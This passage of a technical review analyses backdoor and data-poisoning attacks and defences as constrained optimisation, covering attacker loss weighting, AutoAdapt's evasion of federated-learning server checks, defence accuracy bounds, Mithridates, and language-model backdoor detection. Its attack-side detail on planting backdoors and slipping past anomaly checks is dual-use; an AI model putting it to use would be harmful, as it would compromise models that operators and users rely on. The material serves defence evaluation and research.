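For example, a model with only two parameters might have a main-task gradient g_m of (1, 0) and a backdoor gradient g_b of (0, 2). The combined gradient a_m g_m + a_b g_b has squared length a_m² + 4a_b². If the weights a_m and a_b must sum to 1, this is smallest when a_m is 0.8 and a_b is 0.2. The combined gradient is then (0.8, 0.4), and a small step against it lowers both losses at the same rate. With equal weights it would be (0.5, 1), and the backdoor loss would fall four times as fast as the main-task loss. If the shortest combined gradient has length zero, no small step improves both losses, and the model may be on the Pareto frontier.

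Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov compared the two approaches on a model that reads two-digit numbers. One trigger made it add the digits and another made it multiply them.

| Loss | Main task | Multiplication backdoor | Addition backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 95.76% | 0.99% | 9.59% |
| Equal fixed weights | 94.48% | 94.03% | 93.13% |
| MGDA | 96.04% | 95.47% | 95.17% |

MGDA improved on equal weights by 1.4 to 2.0 points on every measure. (The paper's text reports a main-task gain of 3% or more, but these figures give 1.6 points.) The table compares MGDA with only one set of fixed weights, so it doesn't show how well an attacker could do by tuning them. On ImageNet, a nine-pixel trigger reached 99% BDA and left accuracy unchanged at 69.1%.

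With MGDA, the attacker does not have to choose weights but cannot control where on the frontier the model ends up. For example, the attacker cannot use it to maximize BDA while limiting the drop in main-task accuracy to 2 points.

Fixed weights are sometimes good enough. In *LIRA* (2021), Doan, Lao and colleagues trained an image classifier together with a second network that produces a nearly invisible trigger for each image. They set a hard limit on how far the trigger could change any pixel and, within that limit, used a weighted sum of the losses on ordinary and triggered images. Giving one loss more weight made the classifier learn that task sooner, but didn't change the final accuracy on either task. They settled on a weight of 0.5 for each loss.

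If one set of model parameters minimizes both losses, it also minimizes any weighted sum of them, so how the attacker weights the two losses affects only the path that training takes. Such a set exists when the trigger never occurs in ordinary data and the network has enough capacity for both tasks. When the tasks conflict, the weighting can also affect the final model.

### When no weight selects the right option

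Suppose that an attacker has three options.

| Option | Accuracy drop (points) | BDA |
|---|---|---|
| K | 0 | 60% |
| L | 2 | 75% |
| M | 4 | 95% |

Options K, L and M all lie on the Pareto frontier. If the accuracy drop is limited to 2 points, L is the best feasible option. An attacker using a weighted sum would score each option as BDA − w × drop and choose the highest. L beats K only if 75 − 2w exceeds 60, which requires w below 7.5. L beats M only if 75 − 2w exceeds 95 − 4w, which requires w above 10. No weight satisfies both conditions, so the weighted sum never selects L.

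| Weight w | Score of K | Score of L | Score of M | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60 | 65 | 75 | M |
| 8 | 60 | 59 | 63 | M |
| 9 | 60 | 57 | 59 | K |
| 12 | 60 | 51 | 47 | K |

On a graph of BDA against accuracy drop, the straight line from K to M passes through 77.5% at a drop of 2 points, and L lies below it. A weighted sum never selects a point below such a line, whatever the value of w. Instead, at w = 8.75, the selected option switches directly from a drop of 4 points to no drop.

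Liu, Qiao and colleagues observed a similar jump in a real attack in *LADDER* (2025). They trained a classifier and a trigger on CIFAR-10 using a weighted sum of the classification loss and the size of the trigger, with ten runs per weight. As the weight α on the classification loss rose from 0.425 to 0.475, the trigger quickly became larger and the backdoor more reliable. Outside that interval, changing α made little difference. At 0.45, the results also varied widely between runs. The experiment shows that the weight gave them little control, but random variation in training may account for part of this, so it doesn't prove that their frontier has the same shape as the one above.

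### Penalties and multipliers

A weighted sum charges for every point of accuracy lost, including losses the attacker can afford. The penalty method charges only for breaking the constraint. In the example, the attacker could score each option as

$$\mathrm{BDA} - \frac{\rho}{2}\,\max(0,\ \text{drop} - 2)^2$$

where ρ is the penalty parameter. K and L stay within the bound and keep their full scores of 60 and 75. M exceeds it by 2 points and scores 95 − 2ρ. With any ρ above 10, L wins.

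With only three options, a large enough penalty settles the matter. When the attacker can vary something continuously, a finite penalty usually leaves the constraint slightly broken. A standard toy problem shows this: minimise x² subject to x ≥ 1. The answer is x = 1. The penalty method minimises

$$x^2 + \frac{\rho}{2}\,\max(0,\ 1-x)^2$$

and setting the derivative to zero gives x = ρ/(2 + ρ). With ρ = 2 the result is 0.5, with ρ = 18 it is 0.9, and with ρ = 198 it is 0.99. It never quite reaches 1, so the method raises ρ in stages. Large values cause trouble of their own. At ρ = 198 the function curves a hundred times more sharply where the constraint is broken than where it holds, so no single step size suits both sides. Mathematicians call such a problem ill-conditioned.

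The augmented Lagrangian method avoids the need for an enormous ρ by adding a second term with a multiplier, μ. While x is below 1, it minimises

$$x^2 + \mu\,(1-x) + \frac{\rho}{2}(1-x)^2$$

and after each round it updates the multiplier:

$$\mu \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \mu + \rho\,(1-x)\big)$$

If x is below 1, the multiplier μ grows and pushes x harder toward 1 in the next round. With ρ fixed at 2, each round gives x = (μ + 2)/4.

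| Round | μ at the start | x | Shortfall | μ after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 1.75 | 0.9375 | 0.0625 | 1.875 |

The shortfall halves each time, so x approaches 1 and μ approaches 2. The final multiplier is the rate at which the minimum of x² falls as the constraint is relaxed. Relaxing it from x ≥ 1 to x ≥ 0.99 would lower the minimum by about 0.02, which is 2 × 0.01. In a weighted-sum attack, the attacker has to guess such a multiplier in advance, whereas this method computes it from the constraint.

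### Ranges of normal values as constraints

In 2024 Krauß, König and colleagues, in *Automatic Adversarial Adaption for Stealthy Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, applied the augmented Lagrangian to federated backdoors. They call their method AutoAdapt and offer it mainly as a standard way to test defences. It begins with a new reading of the 2018 loss. Dividing that loss by α, which does not change where its minimum lies, gives

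$$L_{\text{class}} + \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,L_{\text{ano}}$$

This looks like a single round of the penalty method with the penalty parameter fixed at (1 − α)/α, which is about 2.3 when α is 0.3. The match is exact only if L_ano is zero whenever the client's model would pass the server's check, and the 2018 method does not require that.

AutoAdapt supplies the missing condition by describing "normal" as a range. The attacker first trains honest models on the clean data of the compromised clients and records the highest and lowest value of each quantity the server checks. Suppose that the honest models lie at distances between 0.4 and 0.5 from the shared model. The backdoored model's distance c then has to satisfy two constraints:

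$$0.4 - c \le 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad c - 0.5 \le 0$$

At c = 0.45 neither constraint has any effect, so training optimizes only the two tasks. Each constraint has its own multiplier, so a quantity measured in thousandths can still influence training alongside one measured in tens. Krauß and colleagues also reset a multiplier to zero as soon as its constraint holds, because otherwise the constraints for the two ends of a range can work against each other. They justify this with a condition that holds at an optimal solution, but during training it is only a rule of thumb. The loss of a deep network is also not convex, so theory does not guarantee that the method finds the best solution.

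Their standard test had 20 clients, nine of them malicious, the most that still leaves an honest majority. Every client took part in every round and held 2,560 CIFAR-10 images with the same mix of classes. The backdoor made the model label green cars as birds. The attacker knew the server's code, including its defence.

The server checked how far a client's model had moved from the shared one using Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between the two sets of weights, and cosine distance, which depends on the angle between them. Matching the cosine distance of the whole model took four to seven batches of training. In the hardest test, the attacker had to keep both measures within upper and lower limits in each of seven layers, which made 28 constraints. Training took two to four epochs and left two constraints slightly violated, with a total penalty of around 0.00001. The older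 weighted sum worked in the simpler tests after some tuning, but in the layer-by-layer tests it always left at least one layer outside its range.

BDA in the shared model reached 100%. Krauß and colleagues give no main-task accuracy figures for these tests and report only that they saw nothing unusual, so readers can't check whether the accuracy drop stayed within the attacker's bound, ε_adv. AutoAdapt includes both main-task accuracy and backdoor success in the objective and uses the constraints for the server's checks, so it solves a somewhat different problem from one that caps the accuracy drop. The same mathematical framework could include that cap as another constraint.

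The paper's claim of a 15-fold saving in testing effort depends on what one compares.

| Method | Time for one client's ten epochs |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | 10.87 s |
| Weighted sum, one value of α | 25.46 s |
| Weighted sum, nine values of α | 229.11 s |
| AutoAdapt, constraints active for three epochs | 20.50 s |
| AutoAdapt, constraints active for one epoch | 14.62 s |

The 15-fold speedup comes from comparing one run of AutoAdapt, with a single constrained epoch, to nine runs of the weighted sum. That comparison is fair for a researcher who would otherwise try every α from 0.1 to 0.9, but AutoAdapt is only 1.2 to 1.7 times as fast as one run with a well-chosen α. The hardest test, with 28 constraints, needed more than one constrained epoch, so the 15-fold speedup does not apply to it.

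### The adversarial dilemma

A defender facing such an attacker wants no model with both high BDA and high MTA to be feasible. Krauß and Dmitrienko (2023), in *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations*, describe this aim as an "adversarial dilemma" in which the attacker can have an effective backdoor or a model that passes the server's checks, but not both.

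Krauß and Dmitrienko's defence, MESAS, checks six quantities for the whole model and for each layer. The server computes the Euclidean and cosine distances, counts how many weights have increased, measures how widely the weights vary, and records the largest and smallest changes. These quantities were chosen because they affect one another, so shrinking an update to correct its Euclidean distance, for example, also changes its cosine distance. The server then runs statistical tests for signs of two groups among the clients. When it finds them, it discards the smaller group and tests again.

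Some of the six are also hard to control with gradient descent. The count of increased weights doesn't change when a weight moves slightly, unless the weight crosses its old value, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and can't guide training. The largest change depends on one weight at a time, so reducing that weight's change can leave another weight as the outlier.

In the standard test, nine of the 20 clients were malicious and did not try to adapt to MESAS. BDA was 42.9% without a defence. With MESAS, BDA was 1.85% and MTA was 63.6%, the same as when the server averaged only the honest clients' updates. When the clients held very different mixtures of data, MESAS cut BDA from 77.4% to 2.4% and lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, while the other defences tested left BDA above 50%.

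Krauß and Dmitrienko then let the attacker adapt. In a plain weighted sum, small terms have little effect on training. If the main loss is 10 and two added losses are 1 and 0.0001, reducing the last one barely changes the total. Their attacker therefore scales every added loss up to the size of the largest before applying α. This way, they matched four of the six quantities. In a few experiments they also matched the variation among the weights, but main-task accuracy fell sharply. They never matched the sixth quantity, the count of increased weights, along with the other five.

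This is good evidence that the dilemma was real for that attacker, but the rescaled weights were still fixed, so the failure could mean either that no feasible model exists or that the method was too weak to find one. AutoAdapt, which two of the same researchers helped to develop, would be a harder test, but they did not try it against MESAS, and its 28 constraints covered only two of the six quantities. Likewise, a zero gradient shows only that gradient descent cannot find a suitable model directly, not that none exists.

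Researchers testing newer defences have mostly designed adaptive attacks by hand. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection* (2025) tests its defence, which examines the signs of weight changes, against two attacks that imitate the signs of other clients' updates. BDA on CIFAR-10 stayed at 2.3% or below. *Defending the Edge* (2025) uses an attack that combines four evasion tactics at preset strengths, such as a 75% reduction in the size of the update. BDA ranged from 0.12% to 10.92% across five datasets and was highest on CIFAR-10. Neither paper used a solver to find the best strengths. A low BDA at one setting gives only a lower limit on what an adaptive attacker could achieve, as with a single value of α.

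*Integrating Identity-Based Identification against Adaptive Adversaries in Federated Learning* (2025) notes that the term "adaptive attacker" still lacks a concrete definition. Some researchers mean an attacker who tunes the loss, as AutoAdapt does, while others mean one who can disconnect, rejoin as a new client and switch to a different attack. Lachnit and Karame study an attacker who tunes hyperparameters in response to those of the honest clients. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks have broken leading defences, but that all of these attacks targeted defences of a single type, not combinations of types.

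### Searching along the Pareto frontier

Every method so far returns one model for each run. Krauß and colleagues also tried to find Pareto-optimal models with a version of MGDA, but this ruined the models' accuracy. They suspect that the algorithm needs some model weights reserved for each task, whereas the tasks in a backdoored model share all of them. That can't be the whole explanation, because Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used MGDA successfully on models with a single shared output. Another possible cause is that MGDA gives most weight to the objective with the shortest gradient, which received 0.8 in the example above. A measure of stealth that is already close to its best value has a gradient near zero, so it could take almost all the weight and stop the model from learning the other tasks.

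Liu and colleagues do without gradients and weights. Their attacker supplies poisoned training images and knows nothing about the victim's model. The trigger is a slight change to a few of an image's frequency components, the patterns of coarse shading and fine detail that add up to the picture. LADDER searches for triggers with three objectives:

- a low combined classification loss on ordinary and triggered images
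- a small change to the image
- a position among the low frequencies, which blurring and compression tend to preserve

The evolutionary search starts with ten random triggers and produces new ones by exchanging parts between them and randomly altering their strength or position. To evaluate a trigger, the attacker poisons some data with it and briefly trains a substitute model. The search gives priority to triggers on the Pareto frontier of those tested so far and repeats the process for 20 generations. Because it has no gradient to follow, it needs about 210 short training runs at these settings.

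Some triggers on the frontier are useless. For example, a trigger that changes nothing is on the frontier because it is perfectly invisible, but it never activates a backdoor. The attacker therefore specifies a preferred region, such as success above 99% with a trigger size below 0.4. When the search can keep only a limited number of triggers, it favours those closest to this region. At the end, the attacker picks one of the remaining triggers to poison the data.

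On five image datasets, the chosen triggers had a BDA between 99.5% and nearly 100%. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.23 points across all five. The largest drop was 0.62 points, and on one dataset accuracy rose by 0.37. After blurring, compression or a change of brightness, BDA on CIFAR-10 still averaged 90.2%, compared with 73.3% for the visible patch from *BadNets*.

Liu and colleagues also compared their search with a weighted sum. Most of LADDER's triggers fell inside the preferred region, while those from the weighted sum lay well outside it. But the weighted-sum triggers altered pixels and LADDER's altered frequencies, so the search may not account for the whole difference.

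An attacker who has a set of solutions can choose the bound later. In the earlier example with attacks P, Q, R and S, an attacker who had found all four could switch from Q to R after learning that the victim would tolerate a drop of 5 points instead of 2. A single search with a bound of 2 would have returned only Q, and the attacker would have had to search again. The full set also helps someone evaluating a defence see where a slightly looser limit would greatly increase the attacker's success. It can include options like L, which no weighted sum would select.

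LADDER adds the losses on ordinary and triggered images into one objective, so its frontier shows how small or robust a trigger can be at a given combined loss, but not how accuracy trades off against BDA. To find the highest BDA available for each value of ε_adv, an attacker would have to treat the two losses as separate objectives.

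## How is the defender's goal written when the trigger is unknown?

Lachnit and Karame give the defender's goal the same form as the attacker's:

$$\min\{\,\mathrm{BDA} \;\mid\; \mathrm{MTA}_{\text{ideal}} - \mathrm{MTA}_{\text{def}} \le \varepsilon_{\text{def}}\,\}$$

MTA_def is the accuracy of the defended model, and MTA_ideal is the accuracy that an undefended model could reach. The bound ε_def is the most accuracy the defender will give up for protection.

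Without the constraint, a useless model can solve the problem. A model that gives every input the same label has a BDA of zero, as long as that label is not the attacker's target. Some defences come close to this. In *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026), pruning, which removes parts of a network, brought BDA below 50% on three detectors only at settings so severe that the detectors no longer worked on ordinary images.

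The attacker and the defender measure accuracy against different models, even though the defender's formula looks like the attacker's with the sign changed. The attacker compares the poisoned model with the one the same training would have produced without an attack, while the defender compares the defended model with the one training would have produced without a defence. The attacker can also measure BDA because it knows the trigger, but the defender cannot. In the setting that Lachnit and Karame study, the server and the honest clients do not even know whether an attack is under way.

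### Which model is the reference?

Suppose an operator could train the model from the earlier worked example four times, once for each combination of attack or no attack and defence or no defence.

| | Not attacked | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 92.0% | 90.5% |
| Defence | 90.0% | 89.5% |

The attack lowers accuracy by only 0.5 points from the defended baseline of 90%, so it satisfies even a tight ε_adv. The final model is still 2.5 points below the 92% that the operator could have had with no attack and no defence. If ε_def is 2 points, the defence violates its bound when measured from that 92%, but meets it when measured from the undefended, attacked model, because it lowers that model's accuracy by only 1 point.

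Researchers use more than one of these comparisons. *DLP* (Ying and Wu, 2023) asks that a defence applied to untampered data produce a model about as good as ordinary training would, which compares 90% with 92%. *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (Sha, He and colleagues, 2022) aims to preserve the backdoored model's utility, which compares 89.5% with 90.5%. Lachnit and Karame define MTA_ideal as the accuracy achievable without defences. This most naturally means 92%, but they do not say whether an attacker is present.

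In practice, the defender can usually measure only the 90.5%, because finding the 92% would require data known to be clean. Any attack has already lowered this reference accuracy, so the defence appears to reduce accuracy by less than it does.

In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) measured all four cells for a set of published defences. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 with the *BadNets* trigger in 10% of the images. For each classifier, they trained a "twin" with the same recipe and random seed but at most ten poisoned images, too few to plant the backdoor. They then ran the same defence on both. Over eleven runs, the undefended twins averaged 93.71% accuracy, and the poisoned models were 2.06 points lower.

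The defences in the table all cut BDA to 5% or less in every run. Fine-tuning trains the model further on clean data, and NAD is a variant that uses distillation, in which one model learns from another's behaviour. Fine-pruning removes neurons that are barely active on clean images before fine-tuning. ANP masks neurons, and SAU and I-BAU train the model to unlearn its response to triggers. The last column is the first column plus the 2.06 points.

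| Defence | Loss on the poisoned model (points) | Loss on the twin (points) | Defended poisoned model below undefended twin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.13 | 3.07 |
| NAD | 2.10 | 0.33 | 4.16 |
| Fine-pruning | −0.22 | 1.05 | 1.84 |
| SAU | 1.39 | 2.70 | 3.45 |
| I-BAU | 3.85 | 5.70 | 5.91 |
| ANP | 6.50 | 2.49 | 8.56 |

With a bound of 2 points, fine-tuning, fine-pruning and SAU qualify in the first column, fine-tuning, NAD and fine-pruning in the second, and only fine-pruning in the third. NAD's 2.10 is not clearly above the bound, since its confidence interval runs from 1.89 to 2.30, but SAU's loss nearly doubles when the model was never poisoned.

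Most models probably have no backdoor, so operators will usually incur a defence's loss on a clean model. Xu, Xu and Zhu calculate the expected loss from a defence as (1 − p) times its loss on a clean model plus p times its loss on a poisoned one, where p is the probability that the model is poisoned. In the four-model example, with p at 5%, that is 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 1, or 1.95 points. Few papers report the figures needed for this calculation. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 defences and found that most of the papers do not discuss the defence's effect on a model with no backdoor. Only about 48% of the papers at AI conferences and 39% of those at security conferences report accuracy on clean inputs.

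The undefended reference model also has to be properly trained. BackdoorBench, a public benchmark, configures three of its sixteen attacks so that the learning rate never falls, which leaves the victim models undertrained. Defences that fine-tune these models complete their training and so appear to raise accuracy. When Xu, Xu and Zhu corrected the setting for one of these attacks, WaNet, the undefended model's accuracy rose from 91.50% to 94.18%, and the average effect of three defences changed from a gain of 1.84 points to a loss of 0.78. They read 48 defence papers in full and found two whose claim of no accuracy loss depended on these undertrained models.

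### Scoring a defence without the trigger

Even with the reference settled, the defender cannot compute the quantity it wants to minimise. Published evaluations sometimes hide this difficulty. For example, BackdoorBench chooses ANP's threshold for masking neurons by looking at BDA on the test set, which a real defender could not do. With a rule that does not use BDA, ANP's loss on the *BadNets* twin rose from 2.49 to 6.44 points.

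A defender can look for the trigger instead. *DeBackdoor* (2025) tests a finished model by trying out candidate triggers on a few clean inputs. Since BDA changes only when a prediction flips, the method uses a smooth version:

$$\mathrm{cASR} = \frac{1}{b}\sum_{x} \frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda\,\delta(x)}}$$

Here b is the number of clean inputs. With the candidate trigger added to x, δ(x) is the probability the model gives the suspected target label minus the highest probability it gives any other label. Suppose λ is 10 and a change to the candidate raises δ on one image from −0.8 to −0.1. The prediction is still not the target label, so BDA stays at zero, but the image's contribution to the score rises from 0.0003 to 0.27, so the search can use the score to detect progress.

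The defender can also plant a backdoor with a known trigger. *CSO-LLM* (2026) inserts one into some copies of a suspect language model and tunes a detector on the copies. It chooses the detector settings that catch the known backdoor most often while raising a false alarm on fewer than 10% of the copies without it. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) plants a known backdoor and then trains it away, in the expectation that this will also remove an unknown one.

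It is unclear how closely the stand-in must resemble the real trigger. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) calibrated a defence for a small language model in four ways, using all three true triggers, one of them, six unrelated invented symbols, or six ordinary polite phrases such as "thank you". All four cut attack success on triggered prompts from 94% to zero. This is encouraging for a defender who doesn't know the trigger. But if polite phrases work as well as the real triggers, resemblance can't explain the defence's success, and a result on one small model gives little reason to expect the same on others.

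### The stand-in backdoor in Mithridates

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's method, Mithridates, uses a stand-in for the unknown trigger to choose training settings before any attack. It is for engineers who train on data they do not fully trust and do not want to rebuild their systems around a defence. These engineers already search for the hyperparameters that give the best accuracy, and Mithridates adds a second objective to that search.

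The stand-in backdoor is meant to be easier to learn than any backdoor an attacker is likely to plant. For images, it is a patch of random noise covering 5% of the input, paired with a label chosen by the defender. For text, it is a long run of placeholder words. Before using a pattern, the defender checks that an unpoisoned model does not already respond to it, since a random patch can resemble some class by accident. The data may already contain a real backdoor, but the two did not visibly interfere with each other in the experiments.

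To measure how well a training setup resists the stand-in, they train models at a range of poisoning rates and plot BDA against the rate. The curve is flat at first, climbs steeply and then levels off. The resistance point is the rate at which the climb begins to slow, which they approximate as the rate where BDA reaches half its maximum. For their CIFAR-10 model, this is 0.006% of the training data, or three of the 50,000 images.

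The full procedure has four steps:

1. Search for the hyperparameters with the best main-task accuracy, training 99 models.
2. Measure the resistance point with those hyperparameters.
3. Poison the data with the stand-in at twice that rate and search again, training 360 models, for high main-task accuracy and low BDA on the stand-in.
4. Measure the resistance point with the new hyperparameters.

If the poisoning rate in the third step is below the resistance point, the model hardly learns the stand-in under the original settings, so the search has nothing to improve. If the rate is far above that point, only settings that badly damage accuracy can keep the backdoor out. At eight to ten minutes per CIFAR-10 model, the two searches take roughly 60 to 75 hours on one graphics processor, or a working day on the nine that the researchers had.

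The second search has two objectives, with λ now standing for the whole set of hyperparameters and BDA⋆ for success on the stand-in:

$$\max_{\lambda}\ \mathrm{MTA}(\lambda) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min_{\lambda}\ \mathrm{BDA}^{\star}(\lambda)$$

Some search tools return a Pareto frontier, from which the engineer picks a point. Others accept only one objective, and for those Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov combine the two into a weighted sum:

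$$\alpha\,\mathrm{MTA}(\lambda) - (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{BDA}^{\star}(\lambda)$$

The engineer states a tolerable loss of main-task accuracy, Δ, and the fall in BDA⋆ that would justify it, Δ⋆. The weight should make those two changes cancel, so αΔ = (1 − α)Δ⋆, which gives

$$\alpha = \frac{\Delta_{\star}}{\Delta + \Delta_{\star}}$$

For a loss of 3 points in ordinary accuracy and a fall of 100 points in BDA⋆, α is 100/103, or 0.971, though the paper gives 0.967. At this weight, one point of ordinary accuracy counts as much as about 33 points of BDA⋆.

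This weighted sum limits the accuracy loss, although a weighted sum is not normally equivalent to a bound. BDA⋆ cannot fall by more than 100 points, so a setting that loses more than 3 points of accuracy always scores worse than the starting setting. The weighted sum is also stricter than a 3-point bound. If BDA⋆ starts at 50%, a setting that removes the backdoor entirely but loses 2 points of accuracy gains 0.029 × 50 = 1.46 and loses 0.971 × 2 = 1.94. It therefore scores worse than the starting setting, even though it satisfies the bound and has the lowest possible BDA⋆.

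### The price of resistance

The next table gives the results for five tasks. The last column converts each resistance point into a number of training examples.

| Task | Main-task accuracy | Resistance point | Gain | Poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing photos (FashionMNIST) | 92.7% → 90.5% | 0.035% → 0.120% | 3.4× | 21 → 72 |
| Smile detection (CelebA) | 92.8% → 91.4% | 0.031% → 0.121% | 3.9× | 50 → 197 |
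| CIFAR-10 | 89.3% → 86.5% | 0.006% → 0.032% | 5.3× | 3 → 16 |
| ImageNet | 57.9% → 54.6% | 0.004% → 0.010% | 2.5× | 51 → 128 |
| Does one text follow from another? (RTE) | 70.2% → 68.9% | 0.402% → 1.566% | 3.9× | 10 → 39 |

The researchers' claimed three- to fivefold gain holds for every task except ImageNet, which also has the largest accuracy drop, 3.3 points. If ε_def were 2 points, only the smile and text settings would be feasible. The text result is hard to interpret because the final test used about 166 examples, so a drop of 1.3 points is a difference of two answers.

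The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, helps explain why search can increase resistance with these losses in main-task accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the choice of optimiser had an importance score of 0.36 for main-task accuracy but only 0.05 for resistance.

After a fivefold gain, the CIFAR-10 attacker still needs only 16 images instead of three. That increase matters if each image requires a new fake account, but hardly at all if the attacker can upload hundreds from one. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov raised the resistance point about ninefold, to 28 images, but this lowered accuracy by 14.8 points. Raising it a hundredfold, to 312 images, lowered accuracy by 42.4 points, to 46.9%. No operator would accept that accuracy on this task, so hyperparameters alone cannot protect against someone who controls even 1% of the data.

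### Losses in small classes

A bound on average accuracy can also hide a drop in accuracy on rare classes. Hyperparameters that stop a model from learning three odd images may also stop it from learning other rare examples. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested this by removing 90% of the cats from the CIFAR-10 training set, leaving 500. They found, as they had expected, that the more resistant hyperparameters lowered accuracy on cats, but they show the effect only in a graph.

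A limit on the drop in average accuracy can miss severe damage to a rare class. If a class makes up 2% of the test inputs and its accuracy falls by 50 points, average accuracy falls by 1 point, and a defender who allows a 2-point drop accepts the model. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) reports an extreme case in an attack on a classifier that recognises vehicles by sound. The training data had only about 182 truck recordings, so poisoning 0.5% of the whole set affected about a quarter of them. The resulting model scored 87.4% overall but labelled 94.9% of trucks as cars with no trigger present.

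Defences may also protect small classes less well. *RPP* (2026) reports that they miss more triggers in these classes because large classes dominate the statistics the defences rely on.

One remedy is to add a constraint for every class c:

$$\max_{c}\,\big(\mathrm{MTA}^{c}_{\text{ideal}} - \mathrm{MTA}^{c}_{\text{def}}\big) \le \varepsilon_{\text{class}}$$

A per-class bound needs more test data than most defenders have. With 100 test images in a class and accuracy near 90%, the standard error of that class's accuracy is about 3 percentage points, so ε_class would have to be much looser than a bound on average accuracy. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest collecting more balanced data or adding fairness as another objective in the search.

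### Does the stand-in bound real backdoors?

Mithridates is useful only if real backdoors are harder to learn than the stand-in. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov argue that they must be. An attacker who wants a small trigger, a correct label or a complicated behaviour gives the model a weaker signal and needs more poisoned examples. A patch larger than the stand-in might need fewer, but they call such an attack pointless because adversarial patches covering 2–10% of an image can already fool a model that hasn't been poisoned.

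They tested the claim on CIFAR-10 with four backdoors, each altered to need as little poison as possible.

| Backdoor | Resistance point | Gain | Accuracy drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-in | 0.006% → 0.032% | 5.3× | 2.8 |
| Clean-label pattern | 0.018% → 0.066% | 3.7× | 3.5 |
| Two target labels, depending on the true class | 0.053% → 0.143% | 2.7× | 3.3 |
| Single pixel | 0.194% → 0.588% | 3.0× | 2.5 |
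| Pattern that moves and changes size | 0.256% → 0.776% | 3.0× | 3.1 |

All four backdoors needed at least three times as much poison as the stand-in. The new hyperparameters made all four harder to plant, but the gains were smaller than for the stand-in, so a defender who expects an improvement of 5.3 against backdoors in general will be too optimistic.

This supports the stand-in as a rough lower limit, but four attacks are too few to prove that it is one. The tests poison randomly chosen examples, and Muhamed and colleagues found that choosing them carefully can make an attack far more successful. Peinemann and colleagues' attack on linear models needs only one poisoned example, so three noise patches cannot be a lower limit for every kind of model. Mithridates also excludes attackers who use knowledge of the model to design the trigger. Lachnit and Karame object that it assumes an attacker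 who does not adapt to the chosen settings.

The resistance point is the poisoning rate at which the backdoor works about half the time, so an attacker content with 10% success could stay below it. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov themselves note that a model that misbehaves only occasionally can do harm in a self-driving car or a credit decision. I would therefore trust the method to rank two training setups, but much less to certify that a given amount of poison is safe.

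### Setting ε_def

Many recent defence papers don't specify how large the bound should be. *P2P* (2025) writes the defender's goal as a BDA that tends to zero and a change in accuracy of approximately zero. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) also aims for accuracy loss and BDA to approach zero, but adds a measure of whether the defended model restores the correct labels to triggered inputs. BDA alone doesn't capture this. If the attacker's target is a speed-limit sign and the defended model classifies triggered stop signs as yield signs, its BDA is zero but it is still dangerous.

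Two recent papers that state how much accuracy a defence may lose are about attacks. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) stops pruning once clean accuracy has dropped by more than 5%, because further pruning would leave the model unusable. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) stops at a loss of 4 points, and pruning within that limit did not reliably remove the backdoor. A loose limit suits an attack paper because it lets the defence prune more, which makes the backdoor's survival more convincing, but that is not a reason for an operator to accept a loss of 4 or 5 points.

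The choice can decide which defence wins. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) reports these results for a *BadNets* model with 93.13% accuracy and a BDA of 100% before any defence:

| Defence | Accuracy drop (points) | BDA after defence |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | 0.71 | 71.7% |
| ANP | 1.53 | 1.1% |
| CLP, another pruning method | 4.14 | 49.0% |

With a bound of 1 point, fine-pruning is the only feasible defence of the three, and the backdoor still works on most triggered images. With a bound of 2, the defender can use ANP, which almost eliminates the backdoor. Raising the bound to 5 changes nothing, because CLP is worse than ANP on both measures. However, a real defender can measure only accuracy and would need a proxy for backdoor success.

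Some evaluations set an exchange rate without discussing it. BackdoorBench's defence effectiveness rating is

$$\mathrm{DER} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\max(0,\Delta A) - \max(0,\Delta Q) + 1\big]$$

where ΔA is the fall in BDA and ΔQ the fall in accuracy, both as fractions. As long as both are falling, a point of one is worth a point of the other. A defence that removes a backdoor completely and lowers accuracy by 30 points scores 0.85, and one that lowers BDA by 60 points at no cost scores 0.80. The Mithridates example, at 33 to 1, would rank them the other way round.

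An operator could instead compare the harm done by different mistakes. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model handles a million inputs a month, and that a defence would lower BDA by 90 points and main-task accuracy by 1 point. The lost accuracy means 10,000 more ordinary errors a month. If the operator puts the chance of a backdoor at 1% and expects an attacker to submit 1,000 triggered inputs a month, the defence prevents 0.01 × 1,000 × 0.9 = 9 successful triggers a month on average. The defence is worthwhile only if one successful trigger does more harm than about 1,100 ordinary errors. That could be true of a system that controls access to a building but is unlikely for one that sorts holiday photographs. The 1% is the least reliable figure, since there are no known attacks on production models from which to estimate it.

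## Why does it matter that the defender commits first and the attacker adapts?

An operator who has chosen a bound and a defence must still choose one configuration and train with it, and the attacker can often wait to see what it is. Lachnit and Karame point out that this constrains defenders in federated learning more than attackers. Honest clients have to fix their hyperparameters in advance, while a malicious client can change its own to suit its attack.

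The defender is at a disadvantage partly because it chooses its configuration before the attack begins. In federated learning, the attacker also has more information, since compromised clients receive the settings that the server broadcasts, but the server does not see theirs. Finally, the defender's single configuration has to withstand every attack anyone might try, while the attacker needs only one that works against that configuration.

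These disadvantages don't always occur together. A company that trains a classifier on scraped photographs can choose its learning rate after the poison is in the data and keep that choice secret, but it still has to withstand every kind of poison with one configuration.

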